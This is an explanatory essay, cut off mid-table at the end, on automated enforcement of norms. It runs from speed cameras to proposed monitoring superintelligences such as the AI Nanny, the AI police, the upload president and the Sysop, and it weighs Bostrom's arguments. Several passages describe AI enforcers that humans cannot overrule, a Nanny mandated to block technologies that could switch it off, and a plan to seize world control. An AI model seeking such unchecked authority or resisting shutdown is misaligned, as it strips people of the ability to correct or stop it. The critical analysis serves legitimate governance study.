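# Centralised enforcement of norms by AI: the case for and against a monitoring superintelligence

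## What centralised automated enforcement is

In centralised automated enforcement, machines under one authority, or one machine acting as that authority, detect, judge and correct rule-breaking. Speed cameras and red-light cameras already automate parts of this work. The most extreme version, which nobody has built, is a monitoring superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and watches human behaviour to prevent or correct forbidden acts. Interest in such a machine comes partly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology almost certainly brings devastation unless policing and global governance become far stronger, and partly from proposals such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny". Critics object to the surveillance, the errors, the people who would be in charge and the possibility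 that no one would be in charge. Some of these objections apply only to some versions of the idea.

### Norms and their enforcement

A norm is a legal or social rule of conduct whose breach others may sanction, such as a speed limit or the expectation that people wait their turn in a queue. Sanctions explain only part of why people comply. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts two traditions. John Austin and Oliver Wendell Holmes treated law as a system of threats aimed at people who care only about avoiding punishment. H. L. A. Hart replied that people in a working legal system also use its rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct, and so may comply even when they don't expect a penalty. Enforcement involves finding the breaches that still occur, assessing them and responding to them.

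Humans have only ever done this for a fraction of breaches. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) found that 43% of cars broke the limit in free-flowing traffic on 30 mph roads in 2024, and 44% did on motorways. The department measured well away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, and expects the rate across the whole network to be lower. By comparison, the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026) shows that police in England and Wales outside London recorded about one motoring offence of any kind for every 100,000 miles that vehicles travelled in 2024.

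Kolt attributes the general shortfall to the limits of human reasoning and administrative capacity. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, add that officers have limited time, so they concentrate on priority offences and use their discretion about the rest. They argue that legislators wrote many laws on the unspoken assumption that this leniency would continue. Perfect enforcement, in which every breach is penalised or prevented, would therefore change how those laws affect people even if their wording stayed the same.

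Enforcement can also be distributed or centralised. Distributed enforcement is carried out by many separate bodies or people, none of which can act everywhere unchecked. England and Wales, for instance, have 43 territorial police forces, and the courts and ministries are separate from them. Automation is separate from centralisation. A secret police that keeps paper files is centralised but manual, and a hundred towns that each run their own red-light cameras have enforcement that is automated but distributed.

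Automation tends to centralise enforcement. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. An individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Kolt similarly expects AI agents in government to share the same biases and fail in the same places if most of them run on a handful of underlying models.

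### The four stages in a speed camera

Hartzog and colleagues define automated law enforcement as a computer-based system that takes input from unattended sensors, uses an algorithm to determine that a crime has happened or is about to happen, and then responds. They divide the work into surveillance, analysis and action. Answering for errors is a later stage, and it often falls to different people.

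A speed camera monitors traffic by measuring the speed of passing vehicles and recording those above a set threshold. Where the limit varies with traffic, the system must also record the limit shown on the sign at that moment.

Judging a speeding case starts with comparing the measured speed with the limit in force. The number plate then identifies the vehicle's registered owner, who may not have been driving. In England and Wales, a police force next decides whether the case suits a fixed penalty or another outcome. People therefore still have a part in the judging, although cameras detected 98% of the 2,536,194 speeding offences that forces outside London recorded in 2024.

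Intervention takes several forms. Of the motoring offences in the Home Office's figures, most of them speeding, 51% led to a retraining course, 37% to a fixed penalty notice and 12% to court action. Police cancelled a further 490,272 cases. Each force decides whether to offer a course, and practice varies. These measures all follow the offence, whereas a speed limiter prevents the vehicle from going above a set speed. British law requires limiters on heavy goods vehicles, and only 2% of articulated lorries in the Department for Transport's sample exceeded their motorway limit. The department suggests that the limiters may be part of the reason.

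Answering for errors is easy to overlook until something goes wrong, as it did in England in 2025. On 10 September, following a challenge to a speeding offence, National Highways, the company that runs the country's motorways and major A-roads, told the Department for Transport about an anomaly on the M5. In a written statement that December, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, the minister, Lightwood, explained that a slight delay between some cameras and their signs had caused the system to flag drivers who had no time to react to a new limit, or who were speeding only by a limit that had already changed. The fault had occurred about 2,650 times in some 6 million activations since 2021. National Highways had the data feed to the police paused, and police chiefs told forces to cancel pending cases whether or not the fault had affected them. The government promised refunds,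 the removal of penalty points and an independent investigation.

An error rate below 0.1% is probably low by the standards of human witnesses, but the fault lasted a long time and spread widely. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) is hostile to National Highways but quotes the investigation, the Westall review, at length. The review traced the fault to 154 cameras in 22 police areas, and found that National Highways had first heard of a problem in January 2025, eight months before it told the department. Ames counts ten missed opportunities in the review, whose list of failings includes "Voices not heard". The 22 police forces were formally separate, but they shared one camera system, so the same fault affected them all. In November 2026, after tests had found a possible further fault from the same 2019 upgrade, the Home Office withdrew the cameras' type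 approval. *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reported that this in effect made them unusable for catching speeding drivers.

In a smaller case of the same kind, Ireland's state auditor disclosed that defects in two static cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences (Cunningham, 2026, in *C&AG*). In both countries, correcting the errors depended on people and offices outside the system with the standing to contest its output or reverse its effects.

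### From the camera to a monitoring superintelligence

Suppose the camera enforces more norms. Kolt describes AI agents that could search payment records for fraud, look for tax evasion, or watch CCTV for traffic violations and issue the citations themselves. Lazar uses "scope" to mean how much of a person's life power reaches. Judging violations also becomes harder than measuring speed, because careless driving, harassment and fraud depend on context and intent, which no sensor measures directly.

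The system can then be extended to more places. Human surveillance is expensive because it takes labour. Lazar points out that automated surveillance avoids that limit, because face recognition can turn an existing CCTV network into a means of following almost everyone. Wider coverage makes penalties a stronger deterrent even if their size never changes, since a nearly certain fine deters more than an unlikely fine of the same amount.

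Automated monitoring on this scale produces far more evidence than people can examine, which is a reason to automate the judging. Automated judging then flags more breaches than people can act on, which is a reason to automate the penalties. Hartzog and colleagues describe this as a series of ripple effects. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses, gives some idea of where this can lead. The scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by automatically averaging their incomes, a method that a Royal Commission found unlawful. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, whose analysis the paper cites, blame a missing layer between the policy and its operation, with no channel for escalating doubtful cases and no published criteria for testing decisions. The legal scholars van Toorn and Carney call such spaces "algorithmic grey holes", effectively beyond the reach of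 legal remedies. Robodebt was a crude calculation under human ministers, so it is evidence about missing review but provides little evidence about advanced AI.

Enforcement can be automated even when people take part in it. *Inside Baseball* (2026) studies the automated system for calling balls and strikes, in which humans participate but the algorithm has the final say. Much of the older writing on human oversight assumed that a person would have the final say.

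At this stage the system does the work of police, prosecutors and judges in every area of life, which would take something close to superintelligence to do well. A government still has authority over it and can rewrite the norms, order a refund or switch the system off, as the Home Office in effect did with the cameras. The last change removes that authority. This could not happen with a speed camera, which people can easily disable. With a far more capable system, humans might hand over final authority on purpose, or they might find that they can no longer take it back. Kolt notes that disabling an agent more capable than its overseers may prove impossible in practice.

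If the machine's authority covered the whole world, the result would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could also be a singleton, but a monitoring superintelligence that served one state among rivals would not be. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might act only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed from day to day, rather than operate as an enormous bureaucracy. The main risk he names is that a whole civilisation goes bad if its singleton does. Today, a badly run state has neighbours that can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers,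 but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these protections.

### Three arrangements

Debate about AI enforcement often slides between three arrangements that differ in who holds the final say.

In one arrangement, humans enforce norms with the help of AI. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes cases in which an AI technique contributes evidence, but human officers select the suspect and decide whether the evidence shows a violation. This arrangement has its own problems. The same paper cites a child welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania that risked flagging Black families disproportionately because they were already over-represented in its data.

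In another version, AI enforces norms under human command. The AI watches, judges and intervenes, while people set the norms and can stop it. Kolt suggests that those in command could be AI companies, which might direct enforcement to suit their business, or authoritarian governments, which might use it against dissent.

In the last case, AI enforces on its own authority and no person or institution can overrule it. Lazar distinguishes this from command by asking who effectively controls the system. If its designers or operators do, it is their tool and they hold the power. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale they cannot effectively control, the system itself may hold the power. The test is actual control, so a minister who has a legal right to switch the machine off but no practical way to do so does not command it.

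Moving from human command to machine authority exchanges one danger for another. Defenders may propose a well-designed AI that takes no orders from tyrants, but such an AI can also refuse a parliament's orders. If the parliament keeps an off switch, a tyrant could seize it. Alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or overseers intend, does not solve the problem. A perfectly aligned enforcer under human command serves whoever gives the orders, while any mistake in what an enforcer pursues under its own authority remains unless the machine itself corrects it.

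Lazar also separates three questions about any exercise of power: what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. A machine that enforced only good norms and never made mistakes would do well on the first question but could still fail on the other two. The main objections apply to the three arrangements as follows.

| Objection | Humans enforce with AI | AI enforces under human command | AI enforces on its own authority |
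|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance is harmful in itself | Applies wherever the watching is automated | Applies | Applies |
| Errors fall on innocent people | Reviewers can catch some beforehand | Correction comes afterwards, if the commanders allow challenges | Correction depends on the machine alone |
| Full enforcement blocks disobedience and legal reform | Weaker, because staff numbers limit enforcement | Applies in full if the commanders want every breach pursued | Applies in full if the machine pursues every breach |
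| Those in charge will abuse it | Applies, though officers can refuse orders | Applies most strongly | Applies to whoever sets its goals at the start |
| Humans will lose control of it | Weak | Applies as a risk | Describes the arrangement itself |
| The enforcer has no right to rule | Concerns the humans in charge | Concerns the humans in charge | Concerns the machine |

A system can also move from one column to the next without any formal decision. Hartzog and colleagues describe a red-light camera system that identifies the violation, reads the plate, retrieves the driving record, adjudicates by algorithm and posts the citation. A human official gives each case a cursory inspection. Formally, a person enforces the law with a machine's help, but if the official approves whatever appears on the screen, the algorithm decides the cases in practice.

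## The argument from catastrophic acts by individuals

Ordinary enforcement misses most breaches, but societies cope because most breaches do limited harm. The main argument for a far more thorough system concerns acts so destructive that missing even a few would be intolerable. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that future technology might let individuals commit such acts, and that only much stronger policing could then prevent them.

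### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. It also can't put a ball back, because it can't un-invent a technology.

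Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the alternative history, a government that learned of the method early could close its physics departments, but it couldn't explain why without spreading the secret, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and others would destroy many cities in the meantime.

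The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion of the 8 billion people alive), or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

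The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Third, people and states have widely varying motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

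He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, given the available evidence.

### Four types of vulnerability

A Type 1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness can compensate for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions in that year, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because one success would be enough. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

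Catastrophe can also come about without anyone wanting it for its own sake. In Type 2a, powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's arsenal and survived by striking first, so that fear alone might have started the war. In Type 2b, many people gain from slightly harmful acts that together cause devastation, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. Type 0 covers accidents caused by bad luck, which can happen even when people are well coordinated and have weighed the risks. An example would be a physics experiment that unexpectedly turned the planet into strange matter. Scientists consider that outcome extremely unlikely, but their calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo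 nuclear test would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

Surveillance mainly addresses Type 1. It would do little about Type 2a, because the states doing the watching are themselves the dangerous actors. Bostrom notes that stronger control at home may even have made past wars worse, since modern states used it to raise taxes and conscript soldiers, although better monitoring could also help states verify arms treaties. In Type 2b, the harmful acts are usually visible and the damage builds up slowly, so governments can penalise polluters afterwards. Getting enough governments to agree on the rules is harder. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an invention that made organised crime much easier to expand. In Type 0, a monitor looking for forbidden acts would find only a legal experiment by well-meaning people. A superintelligence might understand the physics better than they did and warn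 them, but it could do that without watching anyone else.

### Why Bostrom finds other remedies insufficient

Ending technological development would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing particular lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, while speeding up protective technologies. This policy, which he calls differential technological development, can delay the danger but cannot solve the problem where protection remains much harder than destruction.

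Keeping dangerous knowledge secret has a similar weakness, because other people can rediscover it. Restricting materials works well for some weapons but would fail for one made from things already in every home. Deterrence works on people who care what happens to them, but members of the apocalyptic residual, by definition, would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this undeterrable group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. He doesn't derive the rate from data. It also includes everyone willing to act, and some of them would lack the means or the competence, though fewer would if the weapon were easier to make.

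Persuading such people to want something else might do little against Type 1 threats. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose that the number needed lies between one and 10,000, and that each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely. Then 8,000 willing attackers would be enough in about 98% of cases, and 4,000 would be enough in about 90%. Changing preferences is more promising for Type 2a threats, where a shift in the attitudes of a few powerful states could make a large difference. It could also help while a new technology is still confined to specialist laboratories, which can screen the people they hire.

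The remaining option is to intercept attackers before they act. On the same figures, if 8,000 people each made one attempt to destroy a city, a system that stopped 99% of them would let 80 through. If a single success could end civilisation, keeping the total risk below 1% would mean missing no more than about one attempt in 800,000. Bostrom therefore calls for extremely reliable preventive policing. He illustrates this with the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones.

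Bostrom argues that if a pathogen could kill billions, other states could not accept even one state failing to monitor its citizens or find an equally reliable safeguard. He therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

### What the argument does and does not claim

Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a reason to develop these capacities, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether it outweighs the objections, most of which he deliberately leaves aside. He does mention several, including that such a system would help despots and that people would feel pressure to conform if they believed everything they said was recorded.

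The argument also covers only acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, so it does not support automated enforcement of speed limits, which many drivers break. It does not require a superintelligence either. In the High-tech Panopticon, algorithms flag suspicious behaviour and human officers decide what to do, so the argument leads at most to AI under human command. However, Bostrom does not require the command to be democratic. He says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

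Bostrom doubts that states could wait for clear evidence of a black ball before building a surveillance system, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. He suggests that states could develop the capacity in advance without using it to the full. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use the system that way. The risk would begin when the system was built, whether or not a black ball ever appeared.

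### Torres's supersingleton

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, starts from a similar point: technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses are giving non-state actors unprecedented offensive power. Some scholars have responded that states should become a little "less liberal" and monitor their citizens on a large scale. Torres objects that large-scale surveillance depends on states being able to enforce the law, and that the spread of offensive power weakens this ability. Torres therefore draws a much stronger conclusion, that the only plausible way out, at least from today's perspective, is a "supersingleton", a singleton run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract. Torres presents this as a further reason to prioritise the control problem, that of ensuring that an AI more capable than humans improves human well-being.

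Torres argues by elimination, so the argument depends on every alternative failing. Bostrom, unlike Torres, thinks surveillance technology is making states better at monitoring their citizens, at least in the physical world. If he is right, states run by humans might be able to prevent catastrophic acts without a superintelligence. Torres's solution also depends on the superintelligence being friendly, since nobody could overrule an unfriendly one.

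### Objections and replies

It is hard to know whether the urn contains a black ball. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the hypothesis cannot be tested in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies and the circumstances in which each would appear. Even an invention that killed everyone would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its extinction near-inevitable, even with today's limited governance. He suspects that people choose between the two largely on intuitions from their training, since physicists and chemists have more experience than economists of seeing simple rules produce astonishing effects.

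Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously partly because experts have missed such effects before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. This shows that a danger can be real before anyone understands it, but not how likely another one is. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he doubts that mass destruction is becoming easier for individuals and small groups, and warns about the downsides of relying too much on governance.

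Even if a black ball exists, very few people want a catastrophe. Many violent groups have political aims, so governments can sometimes bargain with or deter them. Those who want destruction for its own sake may be too few or too disorganised to succeed. No one has devastated civilisation so far, which is consistent with this view, but the reason could also be that the necessary weapons have been too hard to make or that existing policing has worked.

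Bostrom replies that in a large enough population, some people will choose almost any action, however self-defeating. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, adds that the damage such people can do depends on the technology of their time. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway. He did not threaten humanity, but a similar person with more powerful tools might. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of what he calls recipes for ruin, cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. The scarcity of willing attackers is therefore less reassuring when anyone could make the weapon than when making it takes a skilled team.

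Defensive technology may keep pace with these dangers. With cheap vaccines or better protective equipment, people could manage a pathogen that would otherwise have been a black ball. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defence as a general strategy, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Nielsen also thinks that some recipes for ruin may be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against, whatever other technologies people had. He finds a cheap method of creating a large black hole implausible, but takes more seriously the possibility of an easily made substance that copies itself without limit. Surveillance faces the same demanding standard, since it too can fail if it misses one attacker, but defence could lower that standard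 by making each missed attack less deadly.

Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom gives up too early on controlling what people invent. Engineers develop technologies in steps that build on one another, so researchers could map the likely branches, identify the catastrophic technologies that Bostrom calls "black balls", and avoid developing them. Ćirković compares this to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part in detail. He acknowledges that the space of technologies may seem too complex to map, but thinks the burden is on sceptics to prove it impossible. However, Bostrom notes that risk assessment can produce hazardous information, and a map of the most destructive inventions would help anyone who wanted to build them.

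Ćirković's other objection is that surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilisation to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. More surveillance could then lead to creeping totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and create a need for still more surveillance.

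The mechanism is plausible, but Ćirković supports it with a novel and with scholarship on totalitarian movements, and does not estimate how large the effect would be. The size matters because, in the earlier illustration, an increase in the residual from 4,000 people to 8,000 raises the chance that there are enough attackers from about 90% to 98%, while an increase from 800 to 8,000 raises it from about 73% to 98%. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and accepts that something like the High-tech Panopticon could be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world.

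Nielsen is also reluctant to accept ubiquitous surveillance and suspects that there are alternatives, but he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means very strong practical guarantees, supported by mathematical proof where possible. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, which encourages him because it leaves obvious improvements to try. He is also surprised that companies such as Apple have done relatively little harm with the information they hold, which in his own case far exceeds what the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. But Apple cannot imprison anyone, so its record is weak evidence of how a body with police powers would behave.

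### A test for the argument

Let *v* be the chance of a catastrophe over some period without a monitor, *e* the share of that risk that a monitor would avert, and *k* the chance that the monitor itself would cause something equally bad and irreversible. With the monitor, the total risk is roughly *v* × (1 − *e*) + *k*, so the monitor reduces the total risk only if *v* × *e* is greater than *k*.

Bostrom in effect suggests that a monitor could pass this test when he writes that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting", but he gives no figures. The quantities may also be connected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new destructive technologies and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as two of the challenges of rapid AI progress, so the same advances could raise both *v* and *k*. If Ćirković is right about radicalisation, it would lower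 *e*.

Passing the test would not be enough to justify a monitor, because the test leaves out everyday losses of privacy and freedom. It also treats the two kinds of disaster as equally bad. Humanity could recover from some events that meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but it could not undo a permanent tyranny. This is a reason to give *k* extra weight.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *v* is 10% over a century and that half of this risk comes from Type 1 threats. A monitor that averted 80% of the Type 1 risk and had no effect on the rest would remove 4 percentage points, so *e* is 40%. If *k* is 3%, the monitor passes, and the total risk falls from 10% to 9%. If *k* is 5%, the total rises to 11%.

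The result also depends on what else people could do. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Suppose these measures halved the Type 1 risk before anyone built a monitor. Then *v* would fall to 7.5%, and the monitor would avert only 2 percentage points of risk. With *k* still at 3%, building it would now increase the total risk from 7.5% to 8.5%.

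## Designs proposed for a monitoring AI

A monitor's design affects how much risk it would remove and how much it would add. The most detailed proposal is the "AI Nanny", a machine more intelligent than any human that would hold back dangerous technologies for up to two centuries. Later writers sought similar protection from less intelligent systems, which might be easier to control. Other designs leave the decisions to human officers or have the machine enforce only a few basic protections. All of these designs are sketches, and their proponents acknowledge many weaknesses.

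### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, presents the idea as a way to delay the Singularity, the point at which AI far beyond human intelligence starts to change the world unpredictably. Much like Bostrom, he argues that nobody can realistically halt technology, and that technology lets people do more and more damage with less skill and money. He adds that a guardian of limited intelligence would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. He thinks a permanent halt would be undesirable, so he wants the guardian to be temporary, like a nanny who leaves when the children have grown up.

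The Nanny's general intelligence is "somewhat above the human level", though Goertzel compares the gap to the one between humans and apes. It has access to powerful surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It controls a huge number of robots, and can also act through robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems in buildings. It has an explicit set of goals and chooses whichever actions it calculates will best achieve them. Its designers would program in:

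- a strong inhibition against changing these goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of common goods such as food, water, housing and computers
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
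- a strong inhibition against actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance
- a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals.

Nothing in the list lets anyone overrule the Nanny, although its designers would choose its goals. It has to listen to people who think it has misread those goals, but it decides whether they are right. It also has to estimate for itself what a majority would think of actions it has not announced. It has a mandate to prevent technologies that threaten its other goals, which could include a device for switching it off. When its term ends, control passes to another AI and not back to humans.

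Goertzel expects the inhibitions to hold, because a machine built to pursue certain goals has no obvious reason to replace them. He regards the corrupting effect of power as a fact about human psychology. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies mainly to systems competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have no such rivals. But it would lack rivals only because it kept everyone else weaker, so his reply assumes that it already has such power.

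The same inhibitions would preserve any mistakes. Goertzel says that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution, and admits that the Nanny could misinterpret even its instruction to be open-minded. He recommends getting a feel for how it works before giving it too much power. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo it.

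Goertzel calls the 200-year deadline arbitrary and says that if nobody had solved the hard problems by then, one option would be to launch the Nanny again. He also accepts that if people learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, although a mandate to hand over control "within" 200 years seems to allow an earlier date.

Installing the Nanny would require either one party to act unilaterally or more cooperation between powerful governments than exists today. Its builders might add a secret override that made it obey only them. Goertzel thinks they would have good reason not to, since anyone who suspected an override might torture them for the password. That threat would deter them less once the Nanny was running and could protect them. His better suggestion is to develop it through an open, international and democratic process. He calls the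 idea of a Nanny "odious", says the same of government, and asks critics for a realistic alternative that is less odious.

### Less intelligent monitors

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin objects that Goertzel's machine is still a superintelligence, so it would bring back the control problems it was supposed to postpone. He assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and that only some other form of AI can stop people from building one. He proposes an "AI police" made of narrow AI, which can outperform people at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence.

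The AI police would look mainly for unauthorised AI research, using monitoring tools in every research centre capable of such work. They would also watch for biological and nuclear threats. One of the examples Turchin draws on is a predictive policing programme in New Orleans, which used software from the company Palantir to identify potential criminals for closer monitoring, based on their social network activity. He says the AI police would do what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots.

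Turchin imagines a route to a single world police force in which the secret service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the United States or China, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. The agency would then take over the world, install the police, and either ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly along a safe path. Such an agency has money and data, and can use openly published research while hiding its own. Its lead might last no more than a year, and it would have to be sure it was ahead. Turchin thinks superior surveillance could show this by revealing rivals' capabilities, and could then become the police system.

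He describes this as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, not as something he recommends. The plan could be "both dangerous and immoral", since it means starting a war against the whole world. An agency that overestimated its lead could cause a world war, and one that succeeded could produce a global government that was totalitarian or run by corrupt officials for profit. He would prefer a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, but thinks it unlikely for now and says it would need AI police too. Still, he concludes that narrow AI could be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence.

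When Turchin was writing, in about 2018, narrow AI was advancing and general AI was lagging. The most capable systems are now general-purpose models, so a secret service might be unable to gain such a lead without building something close to what the police are supposed to prevent.

The High-tech Panopticon also needs only narrow AI, and it leaves far fewer decisions to the machine. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, which uploads encrypted video and audio. Algorithms classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested or otherwise penalised. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body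 parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers.

Bostrom offers this only as an illustration of what very intensive surveillance could look like. He deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder that someone could use the system in other ways. He also mentions alternatives. For example, the software could send an anonymised feed to 100 random citizens and pass the original to the authorities only if at least 10 of them voted for further investigation. A partial version would tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Bostrom also suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before a surveillance system can operate. This would make abuse harder, but any one of those parties could also block the system in an emergency.

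Turchin's other design, described in the working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, would put an upload in charge, meaning a computer model of a particular person's brain. He expects an upload to be easier to control than an artificial mind because it would have human values, understand context and fail in familiar ways. Overseers could also follow its thoughts as an internal monologue. It would struggle to improve itself because its code would be too large and messy to hold in its own memory. By his rough estimate, running it 1,000 times faster would multiply its performance only by the logarithm of 1,000, which is 3 in base 10 or about 7 in base e.

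The ideal candidate for uploading would have studied science and moral philosophy, would agree to be copied many times, and would give up their biological life for the scan. The resulting "AI-president", or preferably a council of different minds, would run a surveillance system that worked as the operating system of most computers. Narrow AI around the upload would record its thoughts, regulate its emotions, reward useful behaviour and check for mental illness. Whoever ran that software would have a great deal of power over the president.

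Turchin lists many problems with the idea. Humans tend to abuse power, their moods fluctuate, and most would not want to be switched off when the job was done. An upload might feel like a prisoner or a slave, and a candidate who looked ideal might be a psychopath. Brain scanning also lags far behind other AI, so he suggests building a functional model of the mind from separate modules and adjusting it until it behaves like the chosen person. But similar behaviour in tests would not guarantee similar values, and Turchin admits that a model that was too simple and effective would be the kind of general AI he wants to prevent.

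### The Sysop

A monitor could instead be extremely intelligent but enforce very little. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, considers a future in which people live in many separate communities, each run by its own AI. If new AIs keep appearing, one of them will eventually attack everyone who lacks strong defences. But if a community's defences are impregnable, its rulers could torture its inhabitants and nobody outside could stop them. Yudkowsky therefore thought it likely that a friendly superintelligence would become a "Sysop", a single operating system underlying the solar system and later all of human space.

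Yudkowsky's Sysop would step in only against aggression or abuse. In his example, a man could use his own matter however he liked, but if he tried to make a laser and point it at someone's home, he would get an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would block the act without altering the person's mind, unlike the God Machine, a philosophers' thought experiment in which a computer changes people's intentions before they commit grave wrongs.

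Enforcing even a few rules can require a lot of surveillance. Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to stop people from even creating an AI that they could torment on a home computer, so it would have to inspect any computation that might contain one. No one would have authority over the Sysop. Yudkowsky argued that humans' tendency to abuse power came from evolution, and that a friendly AI without this tendency could safely acquire as much power as possible. He said this conclusion depended strictly on the premise that power corrupts only humans.

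Yudkowsky wanted a friendly AI to decide for itself whether the Sysop was a good idea, rather than have programmers choose it in advance. The AI would have to favour independent civilisations if no single entity could safely hold such power. He acknowledged that all his speculations might be fundamentally wrong.

### Capability against control

| Design | What it observes | What it may do | Intelligence | Who sits above it | When it ends |
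|---|---|---|---|---|---|
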